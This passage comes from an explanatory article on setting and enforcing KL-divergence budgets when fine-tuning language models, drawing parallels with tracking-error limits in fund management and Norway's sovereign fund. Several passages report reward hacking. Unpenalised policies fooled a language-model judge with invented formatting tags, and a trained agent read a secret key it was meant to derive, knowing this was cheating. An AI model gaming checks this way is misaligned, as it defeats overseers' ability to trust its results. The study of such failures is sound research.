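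The peak is hard to locate but fairly flat. In reinforcement learning with $a/b$ = 3, the best KL is 55 nats. Overestimating the ratio by 10% raises the estimated best KL to almost 100 nats, but stopping there would lose less than 6% of the maximum gain. Overshooting by a given factor loses more than undershooting by the same factor, so a developer who is unsure should choose the smaller budget.

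In the reinforcement learning experiments, $a$ was almost the same for proxy reward models of all sizes, while $b$ fell as they grew, so larger reward models supported larger budgets. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL, so policy size hardly affected the budget. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so there is little reason to tune against them at all.

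Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that a larger KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given KL. If the 2022 result holds in a given setup, the developer should focus on the final distance from the reference, since the penalty coefficient is just one way to reach it.

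The same formula suggests how much a developer benefits from collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model between rounds of tuning. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances $d$ add up, $k$ rounds increase the gain at distance $d$ by $b\,d\ln k$. The peak then moves to $k$ times the distance, or $k^2$ times the KL, so two rounds would support four times the KL budget of one. Gao and colleagues expected this to break down for very small steps and did not test it.

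These experiments are now useful mainly for their method. The models were small by current standards, and the gold score came from another model, so the curves don't measure any gap between that score and what people want. Human or independent ratings of the developer's own policies are better evidence for setting a budget today.

### Later curves

Overoptimisation also appears in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the 2022 reinforcement-learning curve to win rates judged by GPT-4, for policies trained directly on preferences. That curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, the form used for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate but don't settle which formula to use, and the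 formulas can give different predictions at distances the developer has not tested.

Aouad and colleagues connect the budget to the amount of preference data. Their upper bound on the true gain stops rising once $\kappa$ reaches $\log(1 + 2pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that an answer suits a given prompt. They recommend letting the budget grow with $\log(pM)$, since a smaller budget misses possible gains and a larger one risks optimising errors.

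With $p$ = 1, the ceiling on the gain stops rising at a distance of 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000, but the gain proven to be achievable stops growing at about half those distances, 3.5 and 6.7 nats. The theory therefore determines the budget only to within a factor of two, and nobody knows the right $p$ for a real system. The rule is more useful for adjusting an existing budget. Ten times as much data justifies at most 2.3 extra nats.

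Their experiments also support slow growth with noisier labels than the earlier figures covered. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ still explained 95% of the variation in the smallest proxy's peak gain. But these fits describe the height of the peak, not the distance at which it occurs, so they support the recommended budget only indirectly.

### Forecasting the curve before tuning

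A developer can estimate part of the curve without training anything. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact expression for the best possible gain in score. It follows from the implicit-reward formula. Averaging that formula over the tuned policy's answers, and then subtracting its average over the reference's answers, gives

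$$\text{gain} = \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\right].$$

In the two-answer example with $\beta$ = 1, the two KLs are 0.11 and 0.12. Their sum, 0.23, is the gain from raising A's probability from 50% to 73%.

The developer can draw the whole curve by sampling answers from the reference, scoring them and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. The weighted average score minus the ordinary average estimates the gain at that $\beta$, and the weights can be used to estimate the KL. If a stronger judge rates these answers, the same difference in its ratings estimates the true gain. The method doesn't work for large KLs, because the KL estimated from $n$ answers cannot exceed $\log n$. With 1,000 answers, this limit is 6.9 nats, and the estimate becomes unreliable well below it because a few answers have most of the total weight.

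A trained policy may also fall short of the forecast. In tests on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ came close to the theoretical limit, while DPO and the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO stayed well below it.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast the gain in human ratings directly. For small distances, they approximate it as

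$$\text{human gain} \approx A\sqrt{\kappa} + B\kappa.$$

The coefficient $A$ equals $\sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma_{\text{true}}$, as in the square-root law. $B$ describes how the curve bends and is negative when the gain begins to level off. Both come from a sample of answers that several people have rated.

The researchers estimated the coefficients on 30% of the rated items in each dataset and used them to predict the effect of reweighting the other 70%. For summaries, moving 0.10 nats raised the human rating by an average of 0.215 points. The prediction with both terms was off by 0.017 points on average, compared with 0.031 for the square-root term alone.

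They suggest choosing the largest distance at which the forecast gain, minus a margin for uncertainty, stays above the smallest gain worth having, provided the same holds at every shorter distance. They have not tested whether the margin is wide enough, and they checked the forecasts mainly at distances up to 0.10 nats. Even picking the better of two answers usually moves the policy about 0.19 nats from the reference.

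It is hard to tell from such small distances where the true reward peaks. In the earlier example, the true gain was $0.6\sqrt{2\kappa} - 0.3\kappa$ and peaked at 2 nats. At 0.10 nats, the second term removes only 11% of the first term's gain, which a small error in the ratings could hide. The method is better at rejecting a bad score, since an $A$ of zero or less means even the first step of tuning will not help.

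In a small training experiment, Choi and colleagues used DPO to tune a 3-billion-parameter model to an average KL divergence of 0.04 nats from its reference. They estimated the gain by reweighting fixed sets of answers according to the tuned model's probabilities and scoring them with a separate reward model in place of human judges. The estimated gain was 0.021 points, half the 0.042 that ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same KL.

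### Working back from a rare disaster

All these curves describe averages, and an average can be good even when rare outcomes are disastrous. A developer might instead ask how common some harmful event could become within a given KL budget.

Suppose the event has probability $p$ under the reference and $q$ after tuning. To find the worst case, imagine a score of 1 for every answer that contains the event and 0 for every other answer. Exponential reweighting gives the highest average score at a given KL, and here the average score is the event's probability. The reweighting multiplies the probability of every harmful answer by $q/p$ and that of every other answer by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The KL is therefore

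$$\kappa = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

No policy within this budget can make the event more likely than $q$. The entropy inequality that Aouad and colleagues use for their ceiling gives the same bound. For $p$ = 0.1% and $q$ = 22%, the two terms are 1.19 and −0.19, so the budget is 1 nat.

| KL budget for the whole answer | Highest possible rate if the reference's rate is 1 in 1,000 | Highest possible rate if the reference's rate is 1 in a million |
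|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% |

These figures refer to the total KL over a whole answer or task, not KL per token. If the developer averages KL over many prompts, the bound still applies to the event's overall rate, but not to its rate on each prompt. An average of 1 nat could come from 100 nats on one prompt in 100 and none on the others.

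A developer can also use the bound to work back from a limit on harm to a budget. Guaranteeing that a one-in-1,000 event at most doubles in frequency would require a budget of 0.0004 nats, which would rule out almost any useful tuning. This calculation is pessimistic, since the rate would double only if tuning used the whole budget to make the harmful event more likely. But a score that accidentally rewards the event can push the policy toward that outcome. For serious harms, the developer should therefore rely on absolute tests, such as a maximum rate of invented sources, instead of a KL budget.

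### Errors too small to detect

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent also had to choose a KL limit. They study decision-makers who distrust their model of the economy and prepare for the worst alternative within a certain KL of it. They set the limit by calculating how often a statistician with the available data would mistake one model for the other. This *detection-error probability* is the average of the rate of choosing the alternative when the original is true and the rate of the reverse error. It is 50% if the data cannot distinguish the models. Economists commonly use a threshold of 10% or 20% and ignore alternatives that are easier to detect.

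Two bell curves of equal width whose means differ by $\delta$ standard deviations have, as before, a KL of $\delta^2/2$. The best test draws the line halfway between the means, so its error rate is the area of the bell curve more than $\delta/2$ standard deviations below its mean. With $n$ independent observations, the KLs add up and the error rate becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n\kappa/2}\right),$$

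where $\kappa$ is the KL per observation and $\Phi(z)$ the share of the bell curve below $z$. An error rate of 10% corresponds to a total of 3.3 nats, or 0.033 per observation if there are 100.

A manager with an information ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. By this formula, an owner who then tries to distinguish that manager from an equally risky one with no skill will still be wrong 16% of the time.

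In tuning, the method is better suited to limiting the errors a developer plans for than to limiting the policy's drift. Suppose a developer compares a reward model's ratings of 400 answers with a stronger judge's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point. A bias of 0.13 points would have a detection-error probability of 10%. The developer could easily miss a bias of about this size, so a cautious developer should allow for one. A bias of half a point would almost certainly have shown up in the comparison.

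A direct limit on how easily a tester can detect changes in the policy is a poor way to limit harm. A tester would quickly notice a model that starts every answer with "Certainly", but the habit may be harmless. If tuning raised the frequency of a destructive action from once in a million tasks to once in 1,000, a tester would need about 1,600 tasks to tell the tuned model from its reference with an error rate of 10%.

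### Published coefficients

Developers publish KL coefficients more often than the distances that result from them. OpenAI used a $\beta$ of 0.02 for InstructGPT. In 2023, Meta used 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 chat models and 0.005 for the larger ones. DeepSeek used 0.04 for its mathematics model DeepSeekMath in 2024 and 0.001 for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Some other recent training runs have no KL term.

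OpenAI justified its choice of coefficient by testing several values. Human raters preferred the results at around 0.01 to 0.02, while 0 and 2 did badly. The Llama 2 and DeepSeek reports list their coefficients among other training settings without deriving them from a tolerable loss or a measured peak.

These coefficients are a poor guide to the KL budget. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy for $\beta$ = 0.02 would be 1,250 nats from the reference, or about 6 nats per token of a 200-token answer. In practice, developers stop training long before that, so the distance depends more on the length of training than on the coefficient. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a coefficient of 0.001 hardly restricts the policy. If the reference is right 40% of the time, a policy that is always right need only be 0.92 nats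 away. DeepSeek also replaced R1's reference with the current policy every 400 steps, which loosened the restriction further.

Lambert's textbook says that researchers follow KL closely during training and that a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. This check helps catch failures, but it doesn't provide a target for KL. A developer who wants to learn from someone else's run needs to know its final KL over whole answers, its reference and the spread of its reward scores. Copying $\beta$ alone can mislead, because if the new reward model's scores are spread twice as widely, the same coefficient leads to a best policy with four times the KL.

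## Keeping training within the budget

A fund manager who exceeds a tracking-error limit can usually get back under it by trading away some active positions. A developer cannot control KL this directly, because each training step changes all the model's parameters at once and the developer learns the resulting KL only afterwards, from samples. Developers therefore rely on indirect controls, often several together.

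| Control | What the developer sets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Cost per nat, $\beta$ | Final KL |
| Hard cap | Largest KL, $\kappa$ | Cost per nat |
| Controller | Target KL | How quickly $\beta$ adjusts |
| Clipping | Largest change in one update | Total change over many updates |
| Early stopping | When training ends | How efficiently training used the KL |

### Penalties and caps

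In theory, a penalty and a cap lead to the same policy. Suppose $\pi^*$ maximises the score minus $\beta$ times the KL, and its KL is exactly $\kappa$. Any other policy $\pi$ has a penalised score that is no higher, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \beta\left(\kappa - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right).$$

If $\pi$ stays within the cap, the term in brackets is zero or positive, so $\pi$ cannot score higher than $\pi^*$. In the two-answer example, a penalty with $\beta$ = 1 and a cap of 0.11 nats both give A a probability of 73%.

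A fixed penalty and a cap have different effects once the scale of the scores changes. For example, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.5 and normally distributed scores, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 moves the best policy from 2 to 4.5 nats away from the reference. A cap of 2 nats would keep the policy at that distance, which is equivalent to raising $\beta$ to 0.75.

The reward scale can change even within a run. GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. For a 0-or-1 reward, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the model solves a problem half the time, but only 0.1 when it succeeds 99% of the time. As the success rate rises from 50% to 99%, the KL penalty therefore becomes five times weaker relative to the reward, even though $\beta$ stays the same.

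### A controller for $\beta$

OpenAI's researchers met a related problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They rescaled the reward model's scores to a variance of 1 on the reference's answers, but runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds still sometimes ended at quite different KLs. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted $\beta$ after each measurement:

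$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}} \times (1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \min\left\{0.2,\ \max\left\{-0.2,\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\kappa} - 1\right\}\right\}.$$

Here $e$ is the relative error, limited to 20% in either direction. The target $\kappa$ was 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing. The table shows four updates of the controller, with a target of 6 nats, a starting $\beta$ of 0.100 and invented KL measurements.

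| Measured KL | Relative error | Error after clipping | New $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.098 |
| 5.4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.097 |
| 6.6 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.098 |
| 12.0 | +1.00 | +0.20 | 0.100 |

Even a KL of twice the target raises $\beta$ by only 2% per update, so doubling $\beta$ takes 35 in a row. The slow response protects training from noisy measurements, but it can cause overshooting, because $\beta$ keeps rising while the KL is above target, even if the KL is already falling.

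*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run in which adaptive control worked badly. The policy moved far from the reference, the penalty grew until it outweighed the reward, and the reward began to fall midway through training. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), the researchers used a controller and also discarded every run that ended above a KL of 20, because larger values tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the score.

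Controllers have since become less common. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that developers mostly went back to a small fixed $\beta$, or dropped the KL term for reasoning models. TRL, a widely used training library, has removed its controller.

### Clipping and early stopping

Clipping limits how far one update moves the policy from the version that generated the latest answers. In PPO, the standard algorithm, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has changed by more than about 20% in the direction that increases the reward.

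A cap on how much each batch of answers can change the policy limits how fast it drifts from its reference, but not how far. A token that becomes 20% more likely with every batch is more than 100 times as likely after 26 batches. A cap on a fund's daily trading has the same weakness, since a manager can move far from the benchmark in small steps.

PPO's rule also measures the size of a change poorly. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes to a token's probability. Raising it from 0.01% to 1% makes the token 100 times as likely, so PPO clips the update. Lowering it from 99% to 80% gives a ratio of 0.81, which PPO allows. If all other tokens count as one group, the KL divergence is 0.04 nats for the first change and 0.43 for the second. The researchers' method therefore blocks updates based on the change in probability,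 not the ratio.

One study tested several methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve some of the time. Methods without a limit on updates eventually collapsed, even with very small learning rates. The collapse was caused by at most 0.5% of the updates, which followed wrong answers and cut a token's probability by more than 50 percentage points. Blocking only those updates stabilised training.

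Early stopping can limit how far the model moves from its reference. The developer saves copies of the model during training and keeps the last one within the KL budget, or the one that scores highest on a trusted test. The chosen copy then needs a fresh test, because the highest of several scores usually overstates the model's true performance.

A policy stopped at the right KL may still earn less reward than the best policy at that KL. In an experiment with a known reward in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, policies trained for 2 million samples earned clearly less than the optimum at the same KL. Longer training mostly closed the gap.

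### Estimating the KL from samples

Nobody can add up the KL over every possible answer, so developers sample answers from the policy and compare their probabilities under the two models. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discusses the estimators that most training code now uses. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled answer $y$, they are

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

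The table applies them to the policy that gives A 80% and B 20%, with a 50/50 reference. The true KL is 0.193 nats.

| Estimator | Value if the sample is A | Value if the sample is B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| $k_2$ | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| $k_3$ | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

The first estimator is unbiased but noisy, and a small sample can give a negative estimate even though the true KL is never negative. The second is less noisy but biased, and the third is unbiased and not very noisy here. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a less noisy alternative to the first.

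The third estimator, $k_3$, can be badly wrong when the policy has almost abandoned an answer that was common under the reference. Suppose the reference gives answers A and B 50% of the time each, and tuning raises A to 99.9%. The true KL is 0.69 nats, but a sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing no B, in which case $k_3$ gives 0.19. The first estimator gives 0.69 from the same sample. Both estimators are therefore worth recording.

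The samples also have to come from the policy being measured, as the PyTorch documentation warns. If the answers in the 80/20 example came from the reference instead, $k_3$ would average 0.34, which does not equal the KL in either direction. Systems that train on answers from slightly older versions of the policy have a milder form of this problem.

### Putting the penalty in the reward or the loss

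An accurate estimate can still produce the wrong gradient, depending on where it is used. A developer can subtract it from each answer's reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces directly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gives the right gradient on average, while adding it to the loss does not change the average gradient.

This happens because the loss treats the sampled answers as fixed, so it leaves out the main effect of changing the policy, which is to change how often each answer appears. In the 80/20 example, a small increase in A's probability changes $k_1$ at a rate of 1/0.8 for A and −1/0.2 for B. These rates, weighted by how often each answer occurs, add up to 0.8/0.8 − 0.2/0.2 = 0, so on average the penalty does not push the policy in either direction.

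GRPO puts the KL estimator $k_3$ in the loss, which gives a biased gradient. In this example the correct gradient is 1.39, but $k_3$ in the loss gives 1.88. That is the gradient of the KL with the two policies swapped. A coefficient copied from a system that puts the penalty elsewhere can therefore have a different effect.

The direction of the KL can determine whether the penalty prevents a collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies models that may decline to answer and lose points for errors. If the reference declines 10% of the time, a policy that always declines has a KL of only 2.3 nats. With $\beta$ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.023 points, which may be much less than the model would lose through errors if it answered. Once the model almost always declines, both the reward and the penalty provide almost no gradient to bring it back. The swapped KL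 would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero, but it would be difficult to estimate from the policy's own samples for the same reason that $k_3$ misses abandoned answers.

### Large movement on a few prompts

Training logs usually show KL averaged over prompts, which can hide large movement on a few of them. If tuning moves the policy by 50 nats on 2% of prompts and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is only 1 nat, and a check on 100 random prompts has a 13% chance of including none of the affected ones.

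Some systems also clip extreme log-ratios to keep training stable. With a limit of 5 nats per answer, the logged average would be about 0.1 nats instead of 1. Tang and colleagues prove that the error from clipping does not shrink to zero as the number of samples grows. Their bound on the reward model's errors uses how far the policy moves on the worst prompt, not the average one.

A developer should therefore log the unclipped KL for each prompt and look at the highest values. In this example, the 95th percentile is zero, while the 99th is 50 nats. Grouping prompts by topic can show where the policy has moved, much as a fund reports active positions by sector as well as its total tracking error.

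### Adaptive penalties and gradient regularisation

Some recent methods change $\beta$ for reasons other than hitting a target. *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) adjusts $\beta$ in DPO with two loops. A fast loop raises it on batches where preferences are uncertain, and a slow loop responds to a running average of the KL. Chai reports consistent improvements over fixed, scheduled and other adaptive values. The paper is only three pages long, so this is preliminary evidence.

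Chai treats a high $\beta$ in DPO as a cause of excessive drift, although $\beta$ is usually meant to keep the policy close to the reference. A high $\beta$ can have either effect, depending on how long training lasts. At the start of DPO training, the size of an update is proportional to $\beta$, so a higher value moves the policy faster. But if training continued until the policy's probabilities settled, a higher value would leave them closer to the reference.

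*ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries and found that a simple schedule for the KL penalty helped. Without the penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in 40 steps, and accuracy soon levelled off. With $\beta$ set to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy improved for longer.

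Ackermann and colleagues compared reference resets with a gradient penalty, which is a bigger change because it replaces the KL penalty. They argue that a policy exploiting a flawed score often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change to its parameters would lower the score a lot. Penalising the squared length of the gradient steers training toward flatter regions. To estimate the penalty's effect, the method moves the parameters slightly along the gradient, calculates the gradient again and compares the two gradients. This raised update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

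The table gives their results for Qwen 2.5 models. The instruction rows show how often GPT-4.1 Nano chose the model's answer over a reference answer, and the other rows show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Task and reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
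| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, automatic checker | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, automatic checker | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty did best in every row, beating the KL penalty by 1.6 to 16.8 points. But the models were small, and the theory covers continuous actions rather than text. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a region where the score is flat but wrong. The method sets no limit on distance from the reference, so a developer who cares about drift for other reasons still has to measure the KL divergence.

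### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models and agents now set $\beta$ to zero. According to Lambert's lecture, the GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and recent Kimi models use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. The main argument is that a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so staying near the reference matters less. Dropping the penalty also avoids running a second model during training.

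The mathematics rows in the table give this argument limited support. With an automatic checker, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made little difference to the larger one. With a language-model judge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before tuning to 1.9% when it was trained without the penalty. The judge was given the correct answer, but unpenalised policies learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

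Even with a good checker, abilities that it does not test can get worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when $\beta$ is zero, the objective does not depend on the reference. Every policy that always passes the checker then scores equally well, even if it has lost other abilities. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, measured the effect on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

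| | Before tuning | Tuned without KL | Tuned with KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 41% | 61% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 49% | 35% | 48% |
| Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.125 |

Dropping the penalty doubled the gain in mathematics but lowered the score on factual questions by 13 points. Li and colleagues propose a compromise that compares the policy with a mixture of itself and the reference. If the policy has a weight of 0.8 in the mixture, the log-ratio for any token cannot exceed log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, however rare the token is under the reference. They report that this keeps most of the reasoning gain without the loss of reliability.

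Other evidence is more favourable to $\beta$ = 0. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to complete tasks in a computer terminal. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5% to 29.6%. It also improved on two kinds of task it wasn't trained on, from 46.2% to 55.3% on software repairs and from 72.2% to 93.3% on competition mathematics. Lambert, a co-author, says in the lecture that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

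These agents take dozens of steps per task and are often trained on answers from a slightly outdated policy. Lambert argues that the urgent danger is then drift from the policy that generated the answers, not from the original model. Instability grew in tasks with more than 10 turns and was absent in tasks with fewer than 5.

The Tmax training run still limited the policy's movement in other ways. It blocked updates once a token's probability had changed by more than 0.1, capped the size of each gradient, used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and stopped after 500 steps. The researchers tested the model every 100 steps and kept the best version, which mattered because runs often collapsed after step 300.

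Learning from the policy's own answers also limits how far the policy strays, since training cannot reward an answer that never appears. Each step used 8 tasks with 32 attempts each, or 128,000 attempts over the run. Something the policy does once in a million attempts has a 12% chance of appearing in that many. Lambert's textbook cites experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which training on a model's own answers found solutions closer to the original model than imitation of fixed examples did. Forgetting also followed the KL closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.96, which is a good reason to keep measuring the KL even when $\beta$ is zero.

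None of these limits fixes a bad checker. A language-model judge found that 76% of the tasks first generated for Tmax had tests too weak to require a correct solution. Repairing the tasks raised the trained model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier benchmark, from 59.8% to 65.6%. The final model still cheated occasionally. In one task, it read a secret key that it was supposed to work out and submitted the result, even though its reasoning described this as cheating.

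### The cost of extra constraints

Each additional control can also block useful changes. Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2002) measured this cost for funds in *Portfolio Constraints and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*. Their *transfer coefficient* (TC) is the correlation between the positions a manager holds and the positions the forecasts call for, after adjusting both for risk. It extends the fundamental law to

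$$\text{IR} \approx \text{TC} \times \text{IC} \times \sqrt{N}.$$

An unconstrained manager has a TC of 1. In the three-stock fund, the best active positions at a tracking error of 2.6% were +9.9% in A, −3.6% in B and −6.3% in C, with a forecast gain of 0.56 points. Suppose a rule forbids holding less of C than the benchmark does. The best positions at the same tracking error are then +8.7% in A, −8.7% in B and zero in C. Their forecast gain is 0.43 points, so the TC is 0.43 / 0.56, or 0.78.

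Suppose a second rule limits the extra holding of A to 5%. The best positions are then +5% in A, −5% in B and zero in C, which gain 0.25 points with a tracking error of only 1.5%. If the owner required the full 2.6%, the manager would have to sell another 5% of B and buy C, the stock with the lowest forecast. The gain would fall to 0.20 points and the TC to 0.36. When constraints are tight, a tracking-error limit therefore works better as a ceiling than as a target.

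A rough equivalent for tuning is the gain in score divided by the largest gain possible at the same KL. For best-of-16 with normally distributed scores, the ratio is 1.77 / 1.92, or 0.92. In the small DPO experiment by Choi and colleagues, it was about 0.5. Clipping that holds back rare but useful tokens lowers the ratio, as does drift unrelated to the score, such as a habitual opening phrase.

If drift is harmful in itself, the budget should also be smaller when the ratio is lower. A method that achieves half the possible gain should get a quarter of the KL budget, just as a score with half the correlation should.

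The comparison has a limit because some constraints help by stopping the policy from exploiting the score. Such a constraint lowers the gain in score but can raise the true reward. To decide whether to keep one, a developer should compare runs with and without it at the same KL, using a stronger judge's ratings instead of the score.

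## Reviewing the limit against results

Even a well-enforced limit can be too tight or too loose, so a fund's owner needs to compare it with results from time to time. Norway's Ministry of Finance reviews the active management of the country's sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, about every four years. The limit, the fund's use of it and the results are public, which makes the fund a useful test of how much a review can establish.

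### The losses of 2008

The fund began active management in 1998 with a tracking-error limit of 1.5 percentage points. In 2008 it lost 23.3% while its benchmark lost 19.9%, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. If relative returns followed a bell curve and the fund used its whole limit, a gap of 3.4 points would occur about once in 85 years. Norges Bank, the central bank that runs the fund, aimed to use only 75% of the limit in normal times. At that level, the gap would occur once in 1,000 years.

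A better explanation is that the risk model was wrong. Norges Bank (2009) told the ministry that its bond strategies had low correlations in normal markets but shared an exposure to liquidity and credit premiums, the extra yields on bonds that are hard to sell or might default. When investors fled these bonds, the strategies lost money together. The missing shipping factor in the earlier example causes the same kind of error.

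The ministry asked three finance professors, Ang, Goetzmann and Schaefer, to investigate. Their *Evaluation of Active Management of the Norwegian Government Pension Fund* analysed monthly returns from January 1998 to September 2009. Before 2008, the fund had beaten its benchmark by a statistically significant 0.03% a month. Over the whole period the average was 0.02%, which they could not distinguish from zero. Systematic factors, such as liquidity and volatility, explained about 70% of the active returns.

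They also estimated the fund's exposure to these factors from data available before the worst losses, then calculated the losses those exposures implied once markets had fallen. These accounted for much of the actual loss. The bank could have told the ministry beforehand roughly how much the fund would lose in a crisis, although nobody could have used this method to predict the crisis itself.

In its 2010 report to parliament, *The management of the Government Pension Fund*, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance wrote that the fund's 3.4-point shortfall against its benchmark had damaged confidence more than the benchmark's own 19.9% loss. The ministry said this was because the active risks had been identified and communicated less well. Yet Ang and colleagues calculated that active management accounted for less than 1% of the variance of the fund's returns.

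The ministry told the bank to aim for a tracking error of no more than 1 percentage point, but allowed it to exceed this in special circumstances. It also banned borrowing to buy more risky assets and required reports on factor exposures. It required extra limits on risks that tracking error misses, including a minimum overlap between the fund's holdings and the benchmark's.

Ang and colleagues had recommended a target or a band instead of a strict limit, because an owner can easily criticise a manager for exceeding a limit but not for taking too little risk. The ministry rejected this because a target could lead the manager to take more risk than the owner wanted. In *Framework for the management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (2014), Norges Bank asked for a limit of 2 percentage points. The ministry chose 1.25, which has applied since 2016.

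### Room under the limit

The fund's tracking error can rise even if the bank changes none of its positions, because the estimate depends on recent market movements. A strict limit might then force the bank to sell in a falling market. At the end of 2008, the fund was worth 4.2% less than if it had earned the benchmark return that year. In 2009 it beat the benchmark by 4.1 points, which reduced the two-year gap to about 1%. If a limit had forced the bank to close all its active positions at the end of 2008, the fund would have remained 4.2% behind.

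One response is to measure risk over a longer period. The bank used to weight recent daily returns most heavily but now uses weekly returns from the past three years. If a fund's tracking error is 0.4% in calm markets and 1.2% in a crisis, an equally weighted three-year estimate is only 0.52% three months into the crisis. This avoids hasty selling but understates the current risk by more than half. After a crisis, the estimate stays high until the turbulent months leave the three-year window. The estimate for the bank's own fund fell by 9 basis points between 2021 and 2025, mainly because returns from the pandemic dropped out of the calculation.

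Another response is to leave room under the limit. At the end of September 2025, the fund's expected tracking error was 41 basis points, against a limit of 125. Norges Bank told the ministry that staying below the limit lets it keep its positions when markets become volatile and add to them when good opportunities appear. The bank also needs room for unlisted property, because it cannot sell buildings quickly when the measured risk jumps.

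These reasons justify some headroom, but perhaps not this much. The fund's measured risk could triple before it reached the limit. Even the old guideline of using 75% of the limit would allow 94 basis points. According to IPE, a panel of three academics urged the ministry in 2022 to find out why the fund used so little of its limit and to set a clear target for active returns.

If the fund could keep its recent IR of 0.51 at a tracking error of 1.25%, it would beat the benchmark by 0.64 percentage points a year instead of 0.24. On a fund of NOK 21.3 trillion, the difference is about NOK 85 billion a year, which explains why the reviewers wanted an answer. The true figure is probably much lower, because the bank's best ideas may not work at three times the size, and larger trades move prices further against the fund.

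### The 2025 review

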